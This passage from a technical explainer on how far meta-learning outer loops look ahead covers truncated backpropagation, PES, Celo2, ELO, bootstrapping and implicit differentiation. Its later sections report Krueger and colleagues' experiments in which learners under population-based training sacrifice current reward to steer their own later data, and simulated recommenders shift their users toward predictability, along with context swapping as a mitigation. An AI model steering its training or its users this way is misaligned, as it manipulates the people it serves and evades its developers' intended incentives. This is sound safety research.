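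For an effect 100 steps back, the weight is nearly 38,000, which makes the estimate extremely noisy unless the effect has faded. If every step multiplies an effect by ρ, the weighted effect stays bounded only when c is smaller than 1 − ρ. With ρ = 0.99, the average window has to be longer than 100 steps. So random truncation still needs windows roughly as long as the effects last, but to control noise instead of bias.

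To limit the weights, Tallec and Ollivier make a cut less likely the longer the window has already lasted:

c = (α − 1) / ((α − 2)L₀ + d)

Here L₀ is the desired average length, d is the number of steps since the last cut, and α controls how rare very long windows are. With L₀ = 50 and α = 4, the probability of a cut starts at 3% and falls to 1.5% after 100 steps. An effect 500 steps back then gets a weight of roughly 220. With a constant c of 0.02, which gives the same average length, the weight would be about 24,000.

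On influence balancing, training with random windows averaging only 16 steps converged in all five runs. Training with a fixed window of 200 steps converged faster, because the random windows added noise to an otherwise deterministic problem. The gain was small on the more realistic task of predicting the next character of English text. Random windows averaging 50 steps gave a test error of 1.40 bits per character, against 1.43 for fixed windows of 50, but the fixed windows did better on the training data. Neither matched the best published results for similar networks.

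In both tasks, the steps are those of a recurrent system rather than weight updates, but the backward pass has the same form. In principle, some windows have to cover the whole run, which can take too much memory. Vicol and colleagues note that limiting window lengths to a range around K makes the method practical but biased.

*Adaptively Truncating Backpropagation Through Time to Control Gradient Bias* (Aicher, Foti and Fox, 2019) limits bias rather than eliminating it. The user sets a limit on the bias, and the method adjusts the truncation window during training to stay within it. The method relies on effects fading geometrically at long delays, a condition that often fails when the inner loop trains a neural network.

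### Carrying the derivative forwards

Real-time recurrent learning (RTRL) avoids truncation by computing the derivative of the weights with respect to φ forwards during training, as Wu and colleagues did. Multiplying this derivative by the gradient of the current loss gives the effect of all earlier uses of φ on that loss. The outer loop can therefore update φ after every inner update without truncation bias. Hysteresis remains because the stored derivative comes from older values of φ.

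Storing the derivative can take a lot of memory, because it has one entry for every combination of a state variable and an outer parameter. For a model with a million weights, that is two million numbers if φ is a learning rate and a momentum, but 1.8 billion if φ is the 1,762 parameters of a learned optimizer. Multiplying the derivative by the Jacobian of each update can also take a great deal of computation.

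Unbiased Online Recurrent Optimization (UORO) replaces this large matrix with the product of two vectors, one as long as the state and one as long as φ, which together hold about a million numbers in the same example. Random noise in the vectors makes their product correct on average, but any single estimate can be far off. On influence balancing, UORO needed about 30,000 iterations to match RTRL.

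Neither RTRL nor UORO smooths the outer loss. RTRL computes the same derivative as backpropagation through the full run, so its gradient explodes in the same chaotic runs. Both were among the methods that got stuck on the jagged toy problem.

### What K still determines

The table compares the methods, with figures for resource use mostly from Vicol and colleagues. S is the number of values in the inner state, such as the model's weights, and m is the number of particles. F and B are the compute needed for one forward and one backward step. Resource use is given per outer update, and RTRL and UORO can make an outer update after every inner step. The variance column covers only the noise the method itself adds.

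| Method | Computation | Memory | Truncation bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full backpropagation | N(F + B) | NS | None | None added, but gradients can explode |
| Truncated backpropagation | K(F + B) | KS | Yes | None added |
| Random truncation | K(F + B) on average | KS on average | None, if windows can reach N | Grows with the weights on long windows |
| RTRL | PS² + S(F + B) | SP + S² | None | None added, but gradients can explode |
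| UORO | F + B + S² + P | S + P | None | High |
| Full-run ES | mNF | mS | None | Grows with P |
| Truncated ES | mKF | mS | Yes | Low |
| PES | mKF | m(S + P) | None | Grows with P and often with N/K |
| Noise-reuse ES, ES-Single | mKF | At most m(S + P) | None | Grows with P, not with N/K over a full run |

For truncated backpropagation and truncated ES, K limits which effects the outer loop can account for. In the earlier example with ρ = 0.9, a window of six later steps discouraged an act that was worth doing in the long run. With PES or noise-reuse ES, estimates of that act's value would average its full net value of about +1, even with windows of one update, as long as N includes nearly all of the returns.

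K then becomes a practical choice. A shorter window gives more outer updates per run but also more hysteresis, and with PES usually more noise. On the toy learning-rate problem, lengthened to 10,000 updates, Vicol and colleagues found that shorter windows did better with 10,000 particles, and that single-update windows improved substantially with more particles. With K = 10, an outer loop can reward an effect that arrives 4,000 updates later if N is large enough to include those updates, the weights carry over between windows, and there are enough particles to distinguish the effect from the noise.

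## Looking further ahead without unrolling further

PES and noise-reuse ES remove truncation bias only within a run. Looking further ahead requires a longer N or a substitute for the steps beyond it.

### How long each run should last

Making every run as long as possible causes other problems. Early in outer training, a learned optimizer's errors build up over a run, so the later steps often diverge and produce very large, noisy gradients. In *Learned Optimizers that Scale and Generalize*, Wichrowska, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2017) found that once their optimizer had improved, it often found nearly exact solutions to its small training problems early in the run, after which the outer loss contained little information. In a later version, they added random noise to the weights at every update so that there was always something left to optimize.

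They also made the length of the runs random, so that the optimizer would keep working in long runs. They drew the number of windows in a run and the number of updates in a window from exponential distributions with averages of 51 and 250. An average run therefore lasted nearly 13,000 updates, and about one in 50 had more than 200 windows. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the optimizer trained two large image networks about as well as tuned hand-written optimizers for the first 10,000 to 20,000 updates. Progress then stopped, and the loss of one network, Inception V3, settled at about 6.5, compared with about 6.9 for random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

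The long runs did not remove truncation bias, because Wichrowska and colleagues backpropagated through one window at a time. Later work with PES used an unbiased gradient, but its run length N was fairly short.

Most of this later work draws N from a log-uniform distribution, which gives every doubling of the run's length the same probability:

p(N) = 1 / (N · ln(N_max/N_min))

With limits of 100 and 10,000 steps, half the runs end before step 1,000, and only 15% get past step 5,000. Every run starts from step 0, so about a third of all inner updates fall within the first 1,000 steps and about 15% fall after step 5,000.

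A curriculum lengthens the runs as outer training proceeds. For example, the run length N could start at 100 steps and grow by 100 after every 50 runs, reaching 2,000 after 950 runs. The optimizer then learns to handle early steps before later ones. If N grows too quickly, the instability returns. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* tests a curriculum with maximum lengths of 10,000 and 30,000 steps. The 10,000-step maximum was more stable and gave a better optimizer.

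### Celo2 and the hand-set schedule

A learned optimizer can work well on runs far longer than any it was trained on. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) trained one with PES, using windows of 50 updates and run lengths sampled log-uniformly from 100 to 2,000 updates. Half of those runs end before about step 450, and none has more than 40 windows. The training problems were four image classification tasks with inputs shrunk to 8×8 pixels, and the outer loop took 4.5 GPU-hours.

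They then used Celo2 to train a vision transformer, a common type of image model, on ImageNet for 50,000 updates, 25 times the length of the longest run in its meta-training. It beat a tuned AdamW, the standard hand-written optimizer, and reached the final loss of VeLO, an earlier learned optimizer, in about half as many steps. VeLO had taken 4,000 TPU-months to train, on a wide range of tasks that included vision transformers and ImageNet, with unrolls of 200,000 steps, 100 times as long as Celo2's.

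A short N may still be harmful. Celo2's network determines the direction and relative size of the weight changes, but a normalization step fixes their overall size, and the user supplies the learning rate. In the experiments, the rate rose briefly and then fell along a fixed curve. The outer loop therefore never learned a learning-rate schedule, which is where Wu and colleagues had found short-horizon bias. Moudgil and colleagues say that an earlier version, Celo, failed to generalize to large tasks because it also learned the schedule.

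They also tried seven peak learning rates on each task and kept the one with the best final performance. This sweep is a simple outer loop with one parameter and an objective horizon as long as the full run. VeLO set its own step sizes, given only the run length and the training loss during the run. Part of Celo2's advantage may come from this difference.

Two other parts of the recipe also mattered in tests of a simpler Celo2 variant on a language model with 30 million parameters. Normalizing the optimizer's output lowered the validation loss from 3.96 to 3.81. Randomly rescaling the weights of the training networks, which makes four small tasks behave like a more varied set, lowered it from 4.42 to 3.81. These changes help an optimizer handle unfamiliar gradients, which occur both in larger models and late in long runs.

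### Restarting from the middle of a run

ELO, the method introduced in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* in July 2026, extends runs without spending most of the computation on their early steps. It keeps PES with K = 50 and adds a resume buffer, which works as follows:

1. Train for a random number of updates between 100 and 2,000.
2. Find the update at which the loss was lowest. After this point, the loss either rose or stopped improving.
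3. Store the full state of training at that update, including the accumulated perturbations that PES needs. The buffer holds one state, so this replaces the previous one.
4. Start the next run from the stored state with probability 0.8, and from new random weights otherwise.

With these settings, each fresh start leads to four resumed runs on average. If the loss keeps falling to the end of each run, a chain of this length covers about 5,000 updates, and some chains are much longer. The latest step reached in outer training was 5,153 at a resume probability of 0.1 and 91,221 at 0.9, although no single run lasted more than 2,000 updates.

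The buffer therefore changes how far into training the outer loss reaches while K stays at 50. The paper proves that the PES gradient remains unbiased after a restart if the buffer keeps the whole PES state. Like the original guarantee, this proof assumes that φ stays fixed. The buffer makes that assumption less realistic, because a chain of resumed runs can include weights produced by many older values of φ. The proof also does not account for the choice of restart point, which depends on losses that the perturbations have already affected.

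ELO's other component is expert supervision. At every inner step, the learned optimizer and an expert, which is a hand-written optimizer such as Adam, each compute an update, and the model's weights move by a weighted average of the two. The average initially uses only the expert's update and shifts steadily to the learned optimizer's during outer training. The outer loss also shifts, from measuring only how closely the learned update matches the expert's in direction and size to measuring only the loss on the task.

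Researchers can train a learned optimizer to copy the next update of an optimizer like Adam. People chose such optimizers partly because they work in long runs, so imitation passes on some of that long-run performance, even though the loss covers only a single step.

The table gives accuracy on ImageNet after 50,000 updates for two image models, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. The basic learned optimizer is a small network that sets both the direction and size of each update.

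| Optimizer | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic learned optimizer | 65.31% | 32.10% |
| Basic, with curriculum and imitation | 71.91% | 67.65% |
| Basic, with ELO | 74.08% | 75.15% |
| Celo2 | 75.76% | 75.86% |
| Celo2, with ELO | 76.11% | 76.42% |
| AdamW | 75.81% | 74.03% |

ELO raised the basic optimizer's accuracy on ViT-B/16 by 43 percentage points, enough to overtake AdamW, although AdamW stayed ahead on ResNet-50. Celo2, which was already stable over 50,000 updates, gained about half a point.

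The large gain can't be attributed to a longer horizon alone. An ablation, which removes parts of a method to see what each contributes, tested the resume buffer and the expert on a small version of the language model GPT-2 with 30 million parameters. Using the buffer without the expert made outer training unstable. The meta-gradients became much larger and noisier, and the resulting optimizer trained GPT-2 poorly. Expert supervision without the buffer gave a substantial improvement. Adding the buffer helped further, and the advantage grew later in the run, as one would expect from better coverage of long horizons. Because the ablation used GPT-2, it doesn't show how the 43 points on ImageNet divide between the two components.

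Run length also complicates the comparison with the basic optimizer. ELO drew the length of each run uniformly, while the basic optimizer and Celo2 drew theirs log-uniformly. Between 100 and 2,000 updates, the average is 1,050 for uniform sampling and about 630 for log-uniform sampling, so ELO's runs were longer on average even before any restarts.

The best resume probability also depended on the test. On a version of ImageNet with small images and 10,000 updates, 0.1 did best. On GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and about 19,000 updates, larger values did better, and the researchers chose 0.8 from that result. They also report ELO's success on GPT-2 at this size, so that success is somewhat less independent of the choice. The two tests differ in much more than length, so they are only suggestive evidence that longer runs need more frequent restarts.

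### Targets from further along the run

Celo2 and ELO still run every step they learn from and estimate its effect with ES. *Bootstrapped Meta-Learning* (Flennerhag, Schroecker and colleagues, 2021) instead uses later steps to set a target. The method applies the current update rule for K steps, which it will differentiate through. It then continues for L more steps, usually L − 1 with the learned rule and a final ordinary gradient step on the real objective. The outer loss is the distance between the model after K steps and the model after K + L steps. The method treats the later model as fixed and does not backpropagate through the L steps, so they add computation without lengthening the unroll. The outer loop adjusts the rule so that K steps take the model closer to where K + L steps now take it.

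The noisy quadratic with one steep and one shallow direction shows how this looks further ahead. The greedy learning rate for its first update was 0.4. Suppose that K is 1, that the target comes from L more updates at the current rate, and that the outer loss is the average squared distance between the weights and the target. Starting from 0.4, the outer loop then moves the first learning rate to the following values:

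| Further updates in the target (L) | Learning rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.91 |
| 100 | Rises past 2, where training diverges |

With L = 1, the target is a single gradient step away, and the method gives the same result as an ordinary meta-gradient, as Flennerhag and colleagues prove for a general loss. As L grows, the target moves further along the shallow direction, while the steep direction settles after a few updates. Progress in the shallow direction therefore counts for more, and at L = 10 the outer loop arrives at a rate close to 1, which beat 0.4 from the seventh update onward in the earlier comparison.

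At L = 100 the target is always so far along the shallow direction that the outer loop keeps raising the rate. Once the rate passes 2, the steep direction diverges and the target lies further from the minimum than the current weights do, so matching it makes the result worse. Bootstrapping thus introduces a new bias, because the target depends on where the current rule leads, whether or not that is a good place. Bootstrapping can also miss improvements that require a different path, because the outer loop never compares the results of two different rules after K + L steps.

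The last gradient step on the real objective ties the target to something outside the learned rule. Flennerhag and colleagues found in their experiments that using the learned rule for all L steps could derail the outer loop. They prove that bootstrapping can improve performance at step K by more than an ordinary meta-gradient does, but only for suitable targets, small outer steps and a problem without noise. The guarantee covers only step K, so it doesn't show that the model will be better after K + L steps.

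Their first experiment used a gridworld like that of Vuorio and colleagues, with the same outer parameter, but the two objects swapped roles only every 100,000 steps. Ordinary meta-gradients showed no clear benefit from a longer window, but bootstrapping did. One differentiated update with seven more in the target did better than an ordinary meta-gradient through eight updates. Very long targets made the agent slow to adapt. For a given total of K + L steps, a larger K always helped, so the undifferentiated steps only partly replaced the differentiated ones.

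The larger experiment covered 57 Atari games, a standard reinforcement learning test. The baseline differentiated through one update and reached a median score of about 350% of human performance. Bootstrapping with K = 1 and L = 1, which does not extend the horizon, raised the score to about 500%. Matching the agent's predictions of future reward as well as its choice of actions raised it to about 520%. Increasing L to 4, with slightly stronger gradient clipping, raised it to about 610%.

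Flennerhag and colleagues attribute about 30% of the total gain to the larger L, about 45% to a better optimizer for the target step, and about 25% to the way they measured distance. Most of the improvement therefore came from a better-behaved outer loss. When they varied only L, on the game Ms. Pacman, performance rose steadily as L increased. This is the paper's most direct evidence that bootstrapping lengthens the horizon.

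Bootstrapping can help even when training uses as many inner steps as testing. *Learning Large-scale Neural Fields via Context Pruned Meta-Learning* (2023) found this for networks that each store a single signal, such as an image. The paper also notes that the outer loop could lead the model into a local minimum that L more steps cannot escape, which would make the target easy to match but useless for training. Measurements showed that the target stayed better than the K-step model throughout, so this did not happen there.

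### Assuming that training has finished

Implicit differentiation leaves out the path of training altogether. If the inner loop has converged to weights w*, the gradient g of the inner loss is zero there. When φ changes slightly, w* has to move so that the gradient stays zero, which gives

dw*/dφ = −H⁻¹ · ∂g/∂φ

Here H is the Hessian at w*, and ∂g/∂φ is the change in the gradient when φ changes but the weights do not. The formula needs only the final weights, so memory does not grow with the length of the run, and in effect N is infinite.

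In Shaban and colleagues' counterexample, the inner loop moves a weight w towards φ, and the outer loop settled at 0.91 instead of 0.5 when it used a one-step window. The inner loss is ½(w − φ)², so H is 1 and ∂g/∂φ is −1, and the formula gives dw*/dφ = 1. With this derivative, the outer loop reaches 0.5 exactly.

But if the inner run stops early, the formula counts effects that never happen. Suppose w starts at 0 and the run lasts only ten updates with a learning rate of 0.1. The weight covers about 65% of the distance to φ, and the best φ for this run is 0.70. Implicit differentiation still assumes that w follows φ completely, and settles at φ = 0.61. Here it overestimates delayed effects, which is the opposite of the error caused by a short window.

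Large neural networks rarely satisfy the assumption. Training usually stops before the gradient reaches zero, and in flat directions the Hessian has no inverse. A common approximation to the inverse adds up the first K terms of a series:

H⁻¹ ≈ α · [I + (I − αH) + (I − αH)² + … + (I − αH)ᴷ⁻¹]

Each term contains one more factor of I − αH than the last, and this is the same matrix that carries the effect of an earlier update through gradient descent. Cutting the series after K terms gives the same result at the converged weights as a truncation window of K updates. When effects fade slowly, the series therefore needs thousands of terms. Computing them takes less memory than an unroll of the same length, because every term uses the same weights, but it still takes a lot of computation.

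The formula also describes only how the current solution shifts, so it doesn't work for some outer parameters. On a loss with two valleys, it can't show which valley a different φ would have led to. It also gives no signal for learning rates, so the algorithm of Raghu and colleagues cannot tune them. Clarke and colleagues can tune them by applying a form of implicit differentiation before training finishes, but the resulting gradient is approximate.

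### Value functions and the difference between steps and updates

Reinforcement learning already has a standard way to estimate rewards that come after the data ends. A critic, or value function, is a network that predicts the total future reward from the current situation, with later rewards discounted by γ. Adding the critic's prediction to the last observed reward accounts for the steps the agent has not yet taken.

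Meta-learning can go wrong when the outer loop also adjusts the discount factor γ. In *Debiasing Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning by Learning the Outer Value Function*, Bonnet, Midgley and Laterre (2022) point out that the outer loss has its own, usually higher, discount factor γ′, but existing methods take its value predictions from a critic trained with the inner γ.

For example, suppose an agent can choose between an immediate reward of 30 and a reward of 1 at every step forever. With γ′ = 0.99 the steady reward is worth 100, so the outer loss should favour it. But a critic trained with γ = 0.95 estimates the rewards after the first step at only 20, so the value of the whole stream in the outer loss is about 21. This steers the outer loop toward the immediate reward and an even lower γ, which makes the agent still more short-sighted.

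Bonnet and colleagues add a second output to the critic, trained with γ′ and used only in the outer loss. They tested this on a toy task that rewards patience, with γ starting at 0.95 and exact value functions for both discount factors. Without the correction, ordinary and bootstrapped meta-gradients both failed to raise γ, and the agent settled on a short-sighted policy. Both methods solved the task with the correction. Bootstrapping did not make up for the wrong critic because the bootstrapped target also depends on the outer loss.

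On Snake, a game where the player must plan ahead to avoid running into its own body, γ started at 0.8. The corrected agent raised γ faster and learned sooner, but both versions eventually reached the maximum score. Bonnet and colleagues chose these low starting values to make the bias visible, so the bias may do less harm with sensible settings. A learned outer critic also introduces prediction errors, especially in situations the agent has rarely seen. The toy task avoids these errors by using exact values.

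An outer value function extends the horizon in environment steps, the individual actions and rewards of an agent, but not in updates to the agent's weights. It predicts the reward that the current policy would earn if it stayed fixed, so it can credit an action that improves the environment a thousand steps later. It gives no credit for making the next thousand training updates more effective. To do that, a value function would have to predict the outcome of training from the current weights, and learning it would require data from runs long enough to show those outcomes.

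The same distinction applies when the outer loop learns a whole reinforcement learning rule, as in Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), the rule Disco57 beat earlier hand-designed rules on Atari and also worked on benchmarks not used to train it, including the dungeon game NetHack. A second rule, Disco103, was learned from a more varied set of environments and did better still.

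These scores are evidence that a learned rule can transfer and that varied training helps, but they don't measure how many later updates the outer loop accounted for. Celo2 shows that a method with a fairly short horizon can still transfer to much longer runs. A value function in the outer loss would let such a rule learn from rewards much later in an episode, but the number of updates the outer loop accounts for would still depend on K, N and the state that carries over between windows.

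## Whether the window limits incentives to steer later training

Krueger and colleagues tested outer loops in two small environments where a learner can make its own later steps easier by doing slightly worse now. The learner's outputs change the data it will receive, which they call auto-induced distributional shift. The inner loop rewards only performance on the current step. If learners start looking further ahead when an outer loop is added and the loss or reward stays the same, the outer loop has revealed an incentive that ordinary training hid. If a window limits how far ahead these learners look, it should be the interval between outer steps.

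### Two tests with a delayed benefit

In the supervised learning test, the learner receives no inputs and predicts two random numbers, y₁ and y₂, at every step. A hidden state s, which is 0 or 1, determines whether y₁ varies:

y₁ ~ Normal(0, s·σ²)

y₂ ~ Normal(0, 1)

sₜ₊₁ = 0 if ŷ₂ > 0.5, and 1 otherwise

The hat marks a prediction, and the loss is the squared error. Predicting zero for both numbers always minimizes the expected loss on the current step. But a prediction for y₂ just above 0.5 fixes y₁ at zero on the next step, which makes y₁ perfectly predictable. This raises the expected loss by 0.25 on the current step and lowers it by σ² on the next, so it reduces the loss in the long run if σ² is greater than 0.25.

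The reinforcement learning test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous action. With aₜ as the current action and sₜ as the previous one, the reward is

R = I(sₜ = cooperate) − ½ · I(aₜ = cooperate) − ½

Here I is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. This gives four possible rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected at the previous step | −½ | −1 |
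| Cooperated at the previous step | ½ | 0 |

Defecting gives the agent ½ more reward at the current step, whatever it did before. Cooperating gives up that ½ but adds 1 to the next reward, so an agent that always cooperates averages 0 and one that always defects averages −½. The agent cannot observe its previous action, and its policy is a single number that sets the probability of defecting. It learns using REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method, with a discount factor of 0, so only the current reward counts.

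Cooperation is the unwanted behaviour here because it means giving up reward now to improve later conditions, so an agent passes the test if it keeps defecting.

Both tests are special cases of the earlier cost-and-return example, with the whole return arriving one step later. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating loses ½ immediately and returns 1, so its credit is −½ if the window includes no later steps and +½ if it includes one. If the interval set the horizon, an outer loop with an interval of 1 should leave the agent defecting.

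### Population-based training as the outer loop

Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) introduced population-based training (PBT) in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* as a way to tune settings such as learning rates during a single training run. Each learner in the population repeats the same cycle:

1. Train for one interval with its own weights and settings.
2. Measure its performance. The measure can be anything the developer cares about and need not be differentiable.
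3. If it ranks in the bottom fifth, replace its weights and settings with those of a learner from the top fifth.
4. Change the copied settings slightly at random, for example by multiplying each by 0.8 or 1.2, and continue training.

On three-dimensional game levels, 40 learners trained this way reached 106% of human performance on average, compared with 93% for 40 learners with random settings and no copying. The gain was smaller when Jaderberg and colleagues copied only the weights or only the settings.

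PBT has unusual power over what a system learns because it copies weights, and so selects among the policies themselves. An outer loop that only sets a learning rate can influence a policy indirectly. Krueger and colleagues used PBT to tune the learning rate in both tests and scored each learner by its loss or reward at the final step of the interval, rather than by adding up rewards over several steps.

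### Cooperation at an interval of one

Without an outer loop, the learners almost never exploited the delayed benefit in either test. With PBT and a large population, they often did.

To check whether the interval length explained this, Krueger and colleagues replaced PBT in the prisoner's dilemma with a second copy of REINFORCE. This outer loop adjusted the agent's parameters to raise its total reward over the last T steps, where T is the interval. Cooperation appeared only when T was greater than 1, as a horizon account predicts. An agent that cooperates throughout the interval loses ½ at each of the T steps but gains 1 only T − 1 times, because the benefit from the last step arrives after the interval ends. The net gain is T/2 − 1, which is −½ for T = 1, zero for T = 2 and positive for longer intervals.

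PBT led to cooperation even at T = 1, and cooperation became more common as the interval got shorter. Krueger and colleagues had expected this, because shorter intervals give the outer loop more opportunities to act on the population. Cooperation also became more common as the population grew from 10 to 100 to 1,000, since a larger population is more likely to contain a few exceptionally cooperative learners for PBT to copy. Each learner's policy parameter starts as a standard normal random number, so about 1.4% of learners initially cooperate more than 90% of the time. That is about 14 learners in a population of 1,000, and usually none in a population of 10.

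Krueger and colleagues suggest that PBT reveals the incentive in two ways: by optimizing over a longer time than the inner loop, and by exploiting a correlation between a learner's current policy and the state its earlier actions left behind. Only the correlation can explain the result at T = 1. If q is the probability that an agent cooperates, its expected reward at one step is

−½ + q(previous step) − ½ · q(this step)

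The inner loop lowers q because the previous action has already happened, so it can change only the last term. PBT compares whole learners, and a learner that cooperates often now was probably doing so one step ago. When q is higher at both steps, the expected reward is higher.

The reward table makes this effect strong when learners are ranked by reward. Learners that cooperated at the previous step earn 0 or ½, and those that defected earn −½ or −1, so every learner that cooperated ranks above every learner that defected. The current action only affects the order within each group. When cooperation is rare, nearly all the learners that cooperated at the previous step end up in the top fifth.

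Krueger and colleagues illustrate the process with five agents that all cooperate at first, with no inner loop and an interval of 1. One agent then switches to defecting. The table shows the rewards from that point, with one replacement after each step. Replacing an agent copies the policy but leaves the environment unchanged, including its record of the last action.

| Step | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agents 3–5 | Replacement |
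|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, ½ | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 2 becomes a defector |
| 2 | Defects, −½ | Defects, ½ | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 1 copies agent 2, so nothing changes |
| 3 | Defects, −½ | Defects, −½ | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 1 becomes a cooperator |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −½ | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 1 copies a cooperator, so nothing changes |
| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −½ | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 2 becomes a cooperator |

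Under Krueger and colleagues' reward table, both defectors earn −½ at the third step and cooperators start to replace them, so cooperation recovers completely. They stop after the second step and say that the cycle then repeats, but a complete recovery supports their point more strongly than a repeating cycle would.

The example shows how PBT can preserve cooperation, but not how cooperation could start. A single cooperator among defectors earns −1 at its first step and is the first to be replaced. Cooperation needs some learners that already cooperate, or luck in the early rankings. This fits the finding that large populations matter.

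In the prisoner's dilemma, population-based training produced cooperation only with sufficiently large populations and short intervals. These conditions are far from normal practice. Jaderberg and colleagues used populations of 10 to 80, with intervals of 2,000 training steps for a translation model and at least a million game steps for game-playing agents. Longer intervals give the inner loop much more time to push the policy back towards immediate reward.

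### A short-sighted algorithm with no outer loop

A correlation can have the same effect without any meta-learning. Q-learning estimates how good each action is and usually picks the one with the higher estimate. Krueger and colleagues ran it on the prisoner's dilemma with a discount factor of 0 and some random exploration, using each action's average reward so far as the estimate. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent learned to cooperate most of the time.

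If the agent's previous action were equally likely to be cooperating or defecting, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating −½, so the agent would always defect. But the agent usually repeats its previous action. When it has been cooperating, an occasional defection earns ½, which raises the estimate for defecting until the agent switches to it. Every defection after the first earns −½, which lowers the estimate again, and the agent returns to cooperating. In the cooperative runs, both estimates stayed at around −0.07.

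This result depended on starting the agent with one artificial memory of defecting and earning −½, and with its previous action set to cooperate. Without this setup, it always learned to defect. With it, cooperation persisted in runs of 50,000 steps, compared with 3,000 in the main experiment. The control therefore shows that looking no further than the current reward doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but it provides little evidence of how often the problem would arise from an ordinary starting point.

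### A simulated recommender

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a user arrives, the recommender puts one type of article at the top of the page and the user clicks on something. Two things then change. The loyalty of that type of user, which determines how often such users arrive, goes up or down in proportion to their interest in the top article:

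g(x) ← g(x) + 0.03 · W(x, ŷ)

Here x is the user type, ŷ is the type of the top article, g is the loyalty and W is the interest. The user type's interest in that type of article also increases, at a tenth of this rate. The recommender is a small neural network that learns only to predict clicks.

They trained 20 recommenders in parallel, each with its own copy of the environment, and repeated the experiment 20 times with and without population-based training (PBT). Every 10 steps, PBT copied weights from the most accurate recommenders and changed nothing else. With PBT, accuracy rose faster, the mix of users and their interests changed faster, and interests changed more overall. The user base typically collapsed to a single type after a few hundred steps.

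The simulation builds in these shifts, so they also happen without an outer loop. To test whether PBT makes them larger than better prediction alone would, Krueger and colleagues compared recommenders at the same accuracy. PBT caused less shift than ordinary training below 60% accuracy and more above it. They conclude that only fairly strong learners can pick up on the incentive.

That is a reasonable interpretation, but accuracy is an imperfect control. A uniform user base is easier to predict, so accuracy is partly a result of the shift. The comparison also can't show whether PBT favoured recommenders that steered their users or ones whose users happened to become more predictable. Either way, the recommenders that created or inherited predictable users spread through the population. The findings held under other simulation settings as long as the starting mix of users was nearly even and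 loyalty changed faster than interests.

### Swapping environments

If a learner benefits from conditions it has created, moving it to another copy of the environment should remove the benefit. Krueger and colleagues call this context swapping. They train several learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and rotate them at every step so that each learner leaves before the effects of its action arrive. If there are more learners than inner steps between outer steps, no learner returns to the same copy before the next outer step.

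With context swapping, a cooperating learner in the prisoner's dilemma still loses ½, but the benefit of 1 goes to the learner that arrives next. Cooperation therefore raises a competitor's score and becomes a disadvantage in PBT's ranking. In both unit tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to near its level without an outer loop, and it stopped Q-learning from cooperating in every run. It was less effective in small populations with short intervals. With ten learners and an interval of 1, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

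In the recommender simulation, context swapping did not noticeably reduce the shift caused by PBT, and it made learning harder without PBT. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuitable there because the copies of the environment drift apart, so the best recommendations in one may be wrong in another. The same problem would affect most real systems, because a company can't treat groups of users as interchangeable once each has adapted to a different recommender.

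### When the window does bound the incentive

The window limits how far ahead a system is rewarded for influencing its later training only if nothing else in the procedure links later benefits to the acts that caused them. In the earlier example, an act returns −1 now and 0.2 at the next step, and each return after that is 0.9 times the one before. The later returns add up to 2, so the act is worth +1 overall. With a window of four later steps, its credit is −0.31.

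An estimator that corrects for effects outside the window, such as PES, is limited by the objective horizon N instead of the window length. If the run ends six steps after the act, the credit is −0.06 for any unbiased estimator and any window length.

A learned value function, or critic, can also supply the missing returns. After four later steps, returns of 1.31 are still to come. A critic that predicts them accurately restores the credit to +1, and one that predicts only a quarter of them makes it slightly positive. As before, this method accounts for effects on the environment, such as a changed group of users, but not for effects on later weight updates.

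Selection among learners works differently, because it doesn't require estimating the future. Suppose some learners in a population perform the act at every step and others never do. At any step, the current act lowers an acting learner's score, and the returns from its earlier acts raise it. After four earlier acts this score is −0.31, and after nine it is +0.23, while learners that never act score 0. If PBT scores only the tenth step of a ten-step interval, it favours acting learners at the first selection.

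With a five-step interval, the acting learners would rank last at the first selection, but any that survived would rank ahead at the second. PBT replaces only a fifth of the population at each selection, so some would survive if they made up more than a fifth of it. The interval is therefore not a strict limit, because the benefits keep accumulating as long as a learner keeps its policy and its environment. Resetting every environment after each selection would make the interval a strict limit, since a learner could then benefit only from actions taken in the current interval.

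The fourth exception is the correlation that caused Q-learning to cooperate. Suppose a learner acts about half the time, and the correlation between its choices k steps apart is rᵏ. If it simply compares its average reward when it acts with its average when it does not, the difference is

−c + b·r/(1 − ρr)

Here c is the cost, b the first return and ρ the share of the return that remains after each step. The formula is the same as the one for the act's value under a discount factor, with r in place of γ. A learner that ignores the future but tends to repeat its own choices therefore favours the same act as a learner that plans ahead with a discount factor of r. In this example, r must be above about 0.91 for either learner to favour the act. In the prisoner's dilemma it only has to be above 0.5, which means repeating the last choice more than 75% of the time.

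An ordinary truncated meta-gradient avoids all four if every lookahead starts from saved weights and a saved environment, and no one selects among the results. The short lookaheads of Wu and colleagues come close to this, and K does set the horizon there. PBT in the prisoner's dilemma meets none of these conditions. It selects among learners, and they carry their weights and the environments they have shaped from one interval to the next. Their current policies also resemble the past ones that shaped those environments.

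In *Two concepts of an "episode"*, Carlsmith warns against inferring such a limit from how a developer divides up training. He distinguishes the intuitive episode, a natural-looking unit such as one game or conversation, from the incentivized episode, the stretch of time over which training directly pressures a model to optimize. To show that the two can differ, he describes 1,000 agents that each play 100 games, after which the developer keeps the agent that did best in the last game. Each game looks like a separate episode, but an agent that could sacrifice earlier games to improve its last one would have an advantage. Carlsmith adds that such outer loops may exert much weaker pressure than gradient descent. The prisoner's dilemma results are consistent with this, since PBT overcame the inner loop only with large populations and short intervals.

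### Effects that outlast the window

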